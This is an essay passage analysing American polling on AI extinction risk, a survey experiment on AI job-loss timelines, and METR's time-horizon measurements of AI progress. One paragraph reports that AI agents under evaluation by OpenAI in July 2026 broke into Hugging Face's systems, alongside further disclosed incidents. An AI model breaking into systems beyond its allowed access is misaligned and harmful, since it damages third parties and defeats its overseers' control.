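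Most of the 23.4% who said that AI would not cause extinction rejected the claim without giving a reason. Some respondents feared other things more, such as governments using AI against their own citizens. People who trusted human control often argued that a program does only what its programmers tell it. Moss and Sleegers regard many of these comments as misunderstandings, and suggest testing whether correcting them would change anyone's mind.

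Only one category, "not a threat yet", is clearly about timing. It covers about 74 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed. Many of the comments Moss and Sleegers quote from it are about what AI could not do in 2023, rather than how fast it was improving. One person pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't take down text messages reliably. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity and noted that nothing had happened in 39 years. It is reasonable to argue from a record of false alarms, but this argument gives little weight to recent progress.

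Exponential growth bias could still influence these people. Moss and Sleegers observe that AI being harmless today doesn't mean nobody needs to worry about it today. To conclude that, someone must also believe, for example, that AI will not become dangerous soon or that there will be time to react when it does. Both are easier to believe for someone who expects progress to continue in a straight line. But at least three quarters of the people who disagreed gave no reason of this kind. One of them, for example, thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it has no emotions.

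The stated reasons may not be the real ones. Moss and Sleegers warn that people may not know why they hold an opinion and may come up with a justification when asked. A person might also have several reasons but mention only one, and would then still disagree if that one were refuted. The sample was not weighted to match the population, and the study is three years old, so some respondents may well have changed their minds.

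More recent polls also show little sign that people deny the speed of progress. In the Pew data that Yam discussed, only 21% thought people were making AI out to be a bigger deal than it is, while 36% thought people were making it out to be a smaller deal than it is. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority in March 2026 said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

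The Future of Life Institute's poll is a partial exception, because respondents did doubt rapid acceleration when it came to a specific forecast. Its description of Superhuman AI included the view of many researchers that it could follow Expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents thought the step would be quick. Most respondents still wanted a pause.

### Before and after the incidents of summer 2026

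Events in 2026 challenged the belief that AI does only what its makers intend. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed further incidents through September. Current and former Anthropic employees then warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development.

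The most similar polls from before July and from the autumn differ in their wording, their pollster or both, which makes it hard to look for an effect by comparing them. The earlier figure on the pace of development comes from YouGov (2026).

| Subject | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | 71% "too fast" (YouGov, May) | 64% "too fast" (AP-NORC) |
| Extinction | 27% "likely" (Jain, May–June, registered voters) | 33% "high risk" (ABC) |
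| Effect on society | 39% "more harm than good" (Gallup) | 57% "bad" (ABC) |

The share of people who said AI was moving too fast was lower after the incidents than before, probably because the two organisations reach somewhat different people; a real decline is hard to believe. The apparent 18-point jump on AI's effect on society is just as misleading, because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, whereas almost everyone in the ABC poll chose either harm or good. The difference on extinction is small, and the wording and the decision to poll registered voters could explain it.

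YouGov's own comparisons suggest a real increase in concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll on 18–21 September. YouGov also described people in Britain as increasingly worried after that month's warnings. But concern about extinction had been growing since 2025, and the Pew and Quinnipiac figures rose before any of the incidents, so concern might have kept rising through the summer anyway.

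Even a sudden jump in September would be difficult to attribute to the incidents, because the warnings from AI companies came in the same weeks, as did a midterm election campaign in which data centres were a prominent issue. Dreksler and colleagues had complained in January 2025 of a lack of good studies that track the same questions over time. To isolate the effect of an incident, a pollster would need to have been asking the same question every few days when the news broke. On the available evidence, the incidents may have raised concern, but most of the worry predated them.

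### How settled these opinions are

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think that present opinion is a poor guide to future opinion. They argue that most people have never thought for long about a machine that is smarter than humans and pursues its own goals, so they answer pollsters by thinking of a chatbot they have used or a film they have seen. A different question, a news story or a politician they trust could bring something else to mind and change their answer. If people one day see a machine act on its own goals, their opinions might change within weeks.

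Several results fit this argument. Support for a pause ranges from 48% to nearly two thirds depending on how pollsters ask, and hardly anyone who thinks extinction is likely treats it as a top issue. The political split is even stronger evidence because it reversed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more concerned about extinction than liberals, and in the Clearer Thinking study of October 2025 political views did not predict overall concern. By September 2026 liberals were more concerned by 17 points.

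That split also shows why unsettled opinions may not move towards greater concern. People who expect a sudden awakening often fear that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did, and that one side will dismiss the danger because the other takes it seriously. So far, conservatives' concern about extinction has not fallen, but it has not risen as liberals' has. In Gallup's figures, concern fell between 2023 and 2025 even as AI improved.

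Opinions about jobs look more settled. Pew found that 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and Quinnipiac found 70%, while Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports nearly 80% from Gallup. The three organisations got similar answers despite using different wordings and periods. Most people know what losing a job means and can picture it happening to somebody. Few have anything comparable to go on when asked about extinction, and the figure can be 27% or 63% depending on the question.

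## An experiment that told people transformative AI was near

If people are calm about AI because they think it is far off, telling them that it is near should worry them. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this in a survey experiment with 2,440 US adults in March 2024, published in *The Journal of Politics* in 2025. They gave randomly chosen groups different texts and compared their answers. They focused on job loss, the AI harm about which Americans' opinions look most settled.

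### One forecast with three dates

Three groups each read a forecast that "transformative AI" would arrive in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), while a fourth group, the control, got no date. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, but the forecasts emphasized AI that takes over people's work. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), experts in each forecast predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

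The dates were about two, six and 36 years away. Anyone aged 30 or over at the time would be at least 65 in 2060, so most working adults who read the last text had little reason to fear for their own jobs.

Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated. They rated their confidence in those estimates and their worry about job loss. They also said how much they supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), limits on automation, funding for job retraining, and more funding for AI research.

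The three groups given a date differed only in which date they got, so comparing them isolates the effect of timing. Comparisons with the control group are harder to interpret because UC Merced mentions only that this group received no timeline. If its members also didn't read the forecast about jobs, any difference from the other groups could come from the forecast and not from the date.

### What changed and what did not

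Giving people a nearer date for transformative AI generally did not increase their worry about job loss or their support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, they found more worry about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy views.

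The university's longer account is confusing about worry over job loss. It reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that only the 2060 text significantly raised this worry. Neither that account nor the abstract gives effect sizes or margins of error, so readers can't tell from them how much worry each date caused.

Both statements could be true. If the four groups were equal in size, each would have 610 people. The difference between one group and the control group would then have to be about 0.11 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level, while the difference for the other three groups combined would have to be only about 0.09. Suppose the 2026 and 2030 texts each raised worry by 0.10 standard deviations and the 2060 text raised it by 0.12. Only the 2060 text would have a significant effect on its own, and the combined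 effect of the three texts would also be significant, but people who read the shorter timelines would also be slightly more worried than the control group. The gap of 0.02 between the texts could easily be due to chance.

Those effects are invented, but they show that every reported result is compatible with the date making no difference. The results are much harder to reconcile with nearness strongly increasing worry. If the groups were about the same size, the 2060 text probably raised worry at least as much as the others, since only it had a significant effect. UC Merced also reports that people who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people given distant dates.

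The texts barely changed people's forecasts of when automation would happen. Participants who read about the rapid development of generative AI thought automation might come somewhat sooner, but Menon and Zhang did not consider the change meaningful. In the pandemic experiments, by contrast, the corrections changed people's forecasts a great deal, and some of their policy views changed too. An early date is unlikely to worry people who don't believe it, so this experiment provides little evidence about how people would react if they really believed that AI would take their jobs within two years.

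### Construal level theory

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological theory which holds that people think about distant things in abstract terms and near things in concrete ones. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think of well-dressed guests and a couple celebrating their love. The day before, you think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

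Moving the forecast from 2060 to 2026 did not generally make people more worried or more eager for the government to act. A simple application of the theory to AI suggests that it should have. A legal clerk who sees automation in 2060 as a vague idea about the economy should, when given a date of 2026, picture the meeting at which she loses her job and find the threat more pressing.

*Climate Change From a Distance*, which applies this theory to global warming, lists four dimensions of distance: when an event happens, where, to whom, and whether it happens at all. An early date brings job losses closer in time but may also make them seem less likely, and therefore more distant, so the two effects could cancel out. Job losses may also feel remote if people picture them happening to somebody else.

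Concrete thinking may not lead to worry either. People can think about the end of paid work in very abstract terms and still find it alarming. None of the outcomes that UC Merced lists measured how concretely participants pictured losing a job. The experiment is therefore evidence against the simple rule that people worry more about nearer events, but not direct evidence against the theory behind it.

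A more serious problem for the theory, unrelated to AI, is that its basic claim found little support in a large test. Calderon and colleagues tested the claim with 11,775 participants, recruited by 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. To test the effect of time, they repeated an influential 1998 experiment on whether people describe actions more by their purpose and less by their concrete steps when the actions lie further in the future. The original effect was 0.92 standard deviations, and the new one was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16. In the test of likelihood, the effect was 0.03 and indistinguishable from zero.

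Most of these participants were young (their average age was under 22), and Calderon and colleagues tested only how abstractly people think, not what they then do. Hundreds of earlier experiments had tested the theory, and a 2015 review of them found a medium-sized effect. But a 2024 reanalysis corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and found that the direct effect of distance on abstraction was near zero. If moving an event in time barely changes how people picture it, no explanation specific to AI is needed for Menon and Zhang's result. In their abstract, they place it in a larger literature in which making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

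### Would anyone believe 2026?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it was more credible. The 2026 date was 21 years earlier than the 2047 estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A participant who knew this would have been right to doubt that AI would replace teachers and nurses in 2026, whichever experts the text was referring to.

However, Americans in the AIMS survey had already expected artificial general intelligence within about two years, though they may have been thinking of a very capable chatbot. Someone can expect such a chatbot by 2025 and still find it absurd that a hospital could replace its nurses a year later, because they doubt that employers can put AI to use as quickly as it improves.

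Menon and Zhang did not test whether participants found the forecasts credible, and the pattern that suggested this explanation, a significant effect for 2060 alone, may be chance. A simple test would be to ask participants how likely they think the forecast is. If credibility is the problem, people who read the 2026 date should find the forecast less likely than people who read a later date, and those who believe it should worry more than those who don't. The second comparison would be imperfect, because people who believe an alarming forecast may have been more worried to begin with.

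### Firm beliefs and short texts

Another possibility is that people's beliefs about automation are hard to change, whatever date they read. Menon and Zhang call these beliefs "stubborn". Earlier, GovAI's *Trend across time* found that Americans did not think labour market disruption would increase with time. People who don't connect job losses with a particular period have little reason to revise their views when a researcher changes the year.

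Between 2024 and June 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61% to 73%, according to Pew Research Center. Americans over 65 remained a little less likely than others to expect this. General stubbornness about automation could explain why a single text had so little effect, but not why young people's views changed so much in two years.

Personal experience may be more persuasive. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that US workers' fear of losing their jobs rises with the number of hours a week they use generative AI. The fear was concentrated among people who use it for core parts of their occupation, such as programming, rather than for drafting text. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from using AI what it can replace. The job itself may also explain the link, since a programmer has more occasion to use AI than a roofer does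 and perhaps more to fear from it. Still, a programmer who has watched AI do an afternoon's work has better evidence about her job than a paragraph about unnamed experts provides.

A short text can make people worry more about AI, at least for the length of a survey, so Menon and Zhang's texts were probably not too short to matter. Reading them did raise worry when the researchers pooled the groups. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study of more than 10,000 people in which reading about future AI catastrophes also raised concern. In one of the pandemic experiments, a three-sentence correction increased support for social distancing.

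Changing their policy views seems harder. In three experiments Zhang reported in 2019, raising awareness of workplace automation neither increased support for policies to prepare workers for it nor reduced opposition to globalisation (summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines*, 2019). Those experiments predate ChatGPT, so the lack of an effect on policy views in 2024 was not unique to the dates or to generative AI.

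The sample was also large enough to detect a moderate effect. With 610 people per group, a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations would be statistically significant about four times in five. An effect as large as the one on approval of contact restrictions in the German pandemic experiment would almost certainly have shown up, though a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

The choice of policies may explain part of the difference, since a person can become more worried and still dislike every policy on the list. Retraining may not look very useful to someone who has just read that AI could replace programmers, clerks, teachers and nurses, because she may not know which job to retrain for. Support for a basic income also depends on what people think about taxes and work, and most adults had opinions on those long before they heard of transformative AI.

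### Dates, growth rates and newer AI

The experiment does not test exponential growth bias, because participants read a date instead of a growth rate, and someone who cannot estimate compound growth can still understand "2026". To test the bias, researchers could give people a doubling time and help a random half of them work out the date, as in the pandemic experiments. People might also find a date they calculated themselves more persuasive than one from an expert.

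Giving people a date could still affect how much they worry about human extinction. Opinions about extinction seem less settled than opinions about jobs, so a date could affect them more. It could equally affect them less, if people find extinction by 2030 even harder to believe than mass unemployment by then.

The answers also date from March 2024, before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. A forecast of job losses in two years might seem more credible to someone who has since watched AI complete tasks at work, or less credible to someone who remembers earlier forecasts that failed. Menon and Zhang surveyed each person only once, so they could not follow how anyone's expectations changed.

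There seems to be no published replication of the date comparison with newer AI, but two later survey experiments are related. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue. They examined what people knew about AI and automation and what economic effects they expected. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, presented at a conference in April 2026, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk of automation in their own jobs, then measures their economic anxiety and policy views. Its conference summary gives no results, but the design avoids one weakness of the 2024 texts because participants learn about the risk to their own jobs and don't have to infer it from a forecast about everyone's.

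## The time-horizon graph and reasons to doubt a trend

Menon and Zhang's participants read a date for transformative AI, but the only evidence they saw for it was the word of unnamed experts. People who want to convince others that AI is improving fast usually show them a graph. The most popular is METR's, which plots the time horizons of AI models against their release dates and shows an exponential rise. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly post it on X. It also quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who thinks METR's work introduced many people to the case that AI will be a big deal.

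Someone who sees this graph and stays calm may be underestimating the growth, or may have good reasons to doubt that the trend will last or that the graph measures anything important.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals with about five years' experience do the tasks as fast as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for tasks without a reliable time. AI models then attempt the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight attempts per task, while METR's current procedure uses six.

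For each model, METR fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance that the model completes a task, based on how long the task takes a human:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, whatever k is.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and an AI may consistently succeed on some and fail on others. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

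Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the doubling time again, at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

Doubling an AI's time horizon does not make it twice as capable, just as a surgeon who can perform a ten-hour operation isn't twenty times as capable as one who can perform a half-hour operation. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI may be another example of humanity failing to understand exponential growth. They extend the seven-month doubling and foresee AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030", though they add that the trend may not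 apply to real-world tasks. This figure treats a longer horizon as a proportional gain in capability, so people can doubt it, as they can Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress, without making an arithmetic error.

### Six months from GPT-5

METR's January table shows how hard it can be to tell a biased forecast from a cautious one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. GPT-5 came out 164 days later with a horizon of 214 minutes. In August 2025, someone forecasting the horizon six months later could have added 154 minutes every 164 days, the pace between those two models, or kept doubling the horizon at one of METR's three rates.

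| Method | February 2026 | August 2026 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6.4 hours | 9.3 hours | 15 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.8 hours | 13 hours | 47 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 9.4 hours | 25 hours | 171 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 14.8 hours | 62 hours | 1,078 hours |

METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes. The straight line and the slowest exponential were both far too low, and the fastest exponential was somewhat too high. The comparison is approximate because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, after publishing the January table. Before the correction, its figure for Opus 4.6 was 14 hours 30 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 90 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, based on uncorrected figures for both models.

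The straight line and the slowest exponential differ by less than half an hour over six months, but by a factor of three after two years. For the first four months the line is slightly higher, because it continues the fast pace of early 2025. METR's margin of error for GPT-5 alone ran from 117 to 480 minutes, so nobody could have told the two forecasts apart by measuring in the first six months.

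The choice of growth rate therefore mattered more than whether the forecaster understood compounding. Someone who compounded correctly but used a seven-month doubling time would have done hardly better than someone who extrapolated in a straight line. METR didn't publish the 89-day rate until January 2026, so nobody forecasting in August 2025 could have used it. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already mentioned in July that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. That rate gives about ten hours, the best forecast anyone could have made from the published trends.

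### Whether the curve will flatten

Many people respond to the graph by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) accepts this but argues that it doesn't help predict when growth will slow. UN forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released exceeded their prediction.

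Alexander picked these examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. He also describes how airspeed records rose through several generations of engine, each with its own limit, and then stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h. Engineers could have worked out that final limit in advance, but nobody knows enough about intelligence to do the same for AI.

For trends that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so it was about seven years old. Under the version of the rule he uses, the chance that the trend lasts at least s more years is

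7 / (7 + s)

This rule gives the trend a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. The odds depend on when the trend began. If the faster growth since 2024 counts as a separate trend, it was only about two years old, and the rule gives it a 50% chance of ending within another two.

Lindy's law is also a poor substitute for knowing the limit. On day 29 of Wagenaar and Timmers's pond riddle, someone who knew only the weed's age would expect it to spread for another 29 days, although anyone who could see the banks would know that it would run out of room the next day.

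Alexander concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some frightening level must either explain what will stop it or accept Lindy's law as the default. That is a fair demand to make of someone who is certain, but less so of someone who only thinks the trend might break soon, since the chance of that is more than one in five under Alexander's own rule.

METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. But growth toward a distant ceiling would also show no visible slowing yet. In logistic growth, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling were ten times the present horizon, growth would have slowed by only 10% so far. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 ranges from 107 to 161 days, which is too imprecise to reveal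 such a small change. Ten times the horizon of Opus 4.6 is about three working weeks. The data can therefore rule out a ceiling just above today's level, but they can't rule out one that would keep AI from completing month-long projects.

The newest evidence on whether progress is slowing comes from inside Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded, as quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It adds that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, and observed no bottleneck or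 strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

If METR is right, the curve is getting steeper. Outsiders can't check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sceptics point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power grew even faster than its models' capabilities. If spending accounts for much of the acceleration, progress should slow once spending can no longer grow at that pace. That would be a specific reason to expect an S-curve, and people could check it against the companies' accounts.

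### Succeeding half the time

A time horizon measured at 50% success sounds much more impressive than it is for any work in which mistakes have serious consequences. For example, an accountant who got only half of her clients' tax returns right would soon lose her clients.

On METR's curve, a model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The early version of Mythos, for example, has a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly three hours. According to the formula, a model with those horizons would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people about four minutes or less. This figure is calculated from the curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. Still, the calculation shows that a model can have a 50% horizon of two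 working days and not be dependable on tasks that take people a few minutes.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability levels. If so, poor reliability delays AI's usefulness but doesn't prevent it. A four-minute horizon would reach 16 hours after eight doublings, or two years and eight months at one doubling every four months. Nobody has measured the highest levels of reliability, so we don't know whether they follow the same trend.

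AI that often fails can still be useful if somebody can easily check its work. A programmer, for example, can run a program's tests and throw away a bad attempt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices. In a survey, the typical researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months. These figures may overstate the agents' value, since OpenAI sells such agents and its researchers don't pay for them. Still, people who work with the agents every day clearly find them useful, even though the agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks.

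### Too few long tasks

As AI improves, METR needs longer tasks to find out what AI can't do, and long tasks are expensive to time on humans. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the January table, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a margin of error from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR added the early Mythos model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had written in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

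*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16, because policymakers should watch the slope. A reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), largely supports this. It accounts for uncertainty in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is a little over one doubling, so it would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about five months.

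The slope is open to doubt, however. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it had, the doubling time could be different. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

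This could explain part of the acceleration since 2024, because the best models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. But it can't explain the growth above that stretch. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days, which is still much faster than the long-run trend.

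METR has since added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The shortage of long tasks was a good reason to distrust individual measurements in the spring of 2026, but it has not turned out to be hiding a general slowdown.

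### From tests to real work

When METR announced its first results, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that AI couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. It was also unsure how the rapid gains in its tests related to real-world effects.

METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't allow AI to automate all jobs. Its estimates of how long tasks take humans are based on people who are new to a project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who knows the project well works faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no computer can score, and AI does worse on messier tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so AI might manage a week's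 work in one occupation and a few minutes' work in another.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses data on real work published by Google and OpenAI to calculate how long a research task AI can do with 80% success. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. According to Naam, the horizons that METR-style tests imply for current models are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He inferred those horizons from a general index of AI capability because METR had not measured the models directly.

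Part of this gap comes from which people METR timed. Naam notes that an expert might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than they did. If experts were ten times faster on all the tasks, AI would fall short by a factor of about three at OpenAI instead of 33. He concedes that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. But he argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

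OpenAI's own figures look more encouraging. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated rate of unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

Naam and OpenAI can both be right. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's four percentages gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon hardly changed, going from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are uncertain because they concern tasks much shorter than those the four percentages cover, but the October one agrees with Naam's estimate. On this evidence, AI at OpenAI is quickly getting better at long tasks that it sometimes completes, but the range of tasks that people can safely leave to it is growing slowly.

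A sceptic who judges AI by the work she can hand over without checking would therefore have seen little progress in 2026, while an enthusiast who judges it by its most impressive results would have seen a lot. Progress also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models.

### Self-driving cars and other early promises

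People who have followed AI for a while remember demonstrations that led them to expect more progress than followed. *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) argues that the full size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. Researchers once assumed that a computer would have to think to play chess, until programs played well by searching through moves. Self-driving cars did well in a 2007 competition, but on public roads they met problems that nobody had listed. People disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and one car drove into wet concrete.

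For his dissertation, Meikle asked Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles travelled in the United States. Russell thought it might happen by 2025 or 2030. Meikle also asked 100 members of the public, whose median answer was 2055. People still drove nearly all of those miles in 2025, and reaching 90% by 2030 looks very unlikely. The public was closer to the truth than Russell about 2025, and probably about 2030.

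One expert and one technology are not much of a track record. The 100 people also didn't give their reasons. They may have foreseen problems such as wet concrete and traffic cones, or picked a distant year because the idea sounded futuristic. Someone who always expects technology to arrive late will be right about every delay, whether or not they understand its cause.

Self-driving cars may also be a misleading guide to AI that writes software. A car has to handle almost every situation, and its mistakes can kill someone, so the public sees little benefit until the technology is very reliable. When AI writes code that fails, it can try again. The comparison with driving seems more apt for work such as nursing or air traffic control.

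Doubters have been badly wrong too. *The AI Progress Paradox* itself mentions recent confident predictions that AI would need a long time to do something it then did almost at once. The essay observed that AI in 2023 mostly succeeded at tasks a person could do in a few minutes, in a single pass and without background knowledge. It warned against assuming that AI would soon manage long, creative work that requires repeated revision. Less than three years later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, and METR's typical example of such a task is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem.

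Even people who take rapid progress seriously have underestimated it. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team at Anthropic had not expected to find much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

The essay's doubts were still reasoned, because it named the kinds of work that AI would struggle with, so events could prove it right or wrong about each. It was wrong about long tasks with many revisions, at least in software, but it may yet be right about creative work. In METR's November tests, AI models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI intensively on mathematics and code because a computer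 can check the answers, but it is harder to train AI to choose a promising research question, since people may not know for years whether the choice was good.

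## Essays comparing AI with February 2020

In February 2020, a few people extrapolated the growth in coronavirus infections and foresaw a pandemic, while most people were still planning holidays. Two essays argued that the public is now making the same mistake with AI by failing to extrapolate its progress.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* on his website on 27 September 2025. Talk of an AI bubble reminded him of the politicians and journalists who had treated the pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend made it obvious. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI start-up OthersideAI, wrote *Something Big Is Happening* for family and friends outside the industry. He published it on 9 February 2026 and posted it on X the next day. Fortune ran a shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). He thought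 the world was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

Both men make four claims, and the comparison with the pandemic needs all of them.

| Claim | Schrittwieser's support | Shumer's support |
|---|---|---|
| AI is improving exponentially | METR's time horizons and a test of professional work | A list of milestones, METR's time horizons and his own experience |
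| The growth will last long enough to matter | Trends that have held for years rarely stop suddenly | AI now helps to build better AI |
| The effects will be large | AI nearly matches experts in many occupations | AI does his technical work and can replace most work done on a computer |
| Most people are missing it | They judge AI by its present mistakes, or by two similar models in a row | They judge AI by old or free versions |

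### Schrittwieser's trend lines

Schrittwieser wrote mostly about exponential growth. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour time horizon, was seven months old. METR had originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, so the trend predicted a horizon of about two hours, and the newest models had slightly exceeded that. This was a fair test, because METR had published the trend before those models came out. But it covered only one doubling, which is too short to tell an exponential from a straight line.

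Since METR's tasks are mostly about software, he also used GDPval, an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, almost matched the experts.

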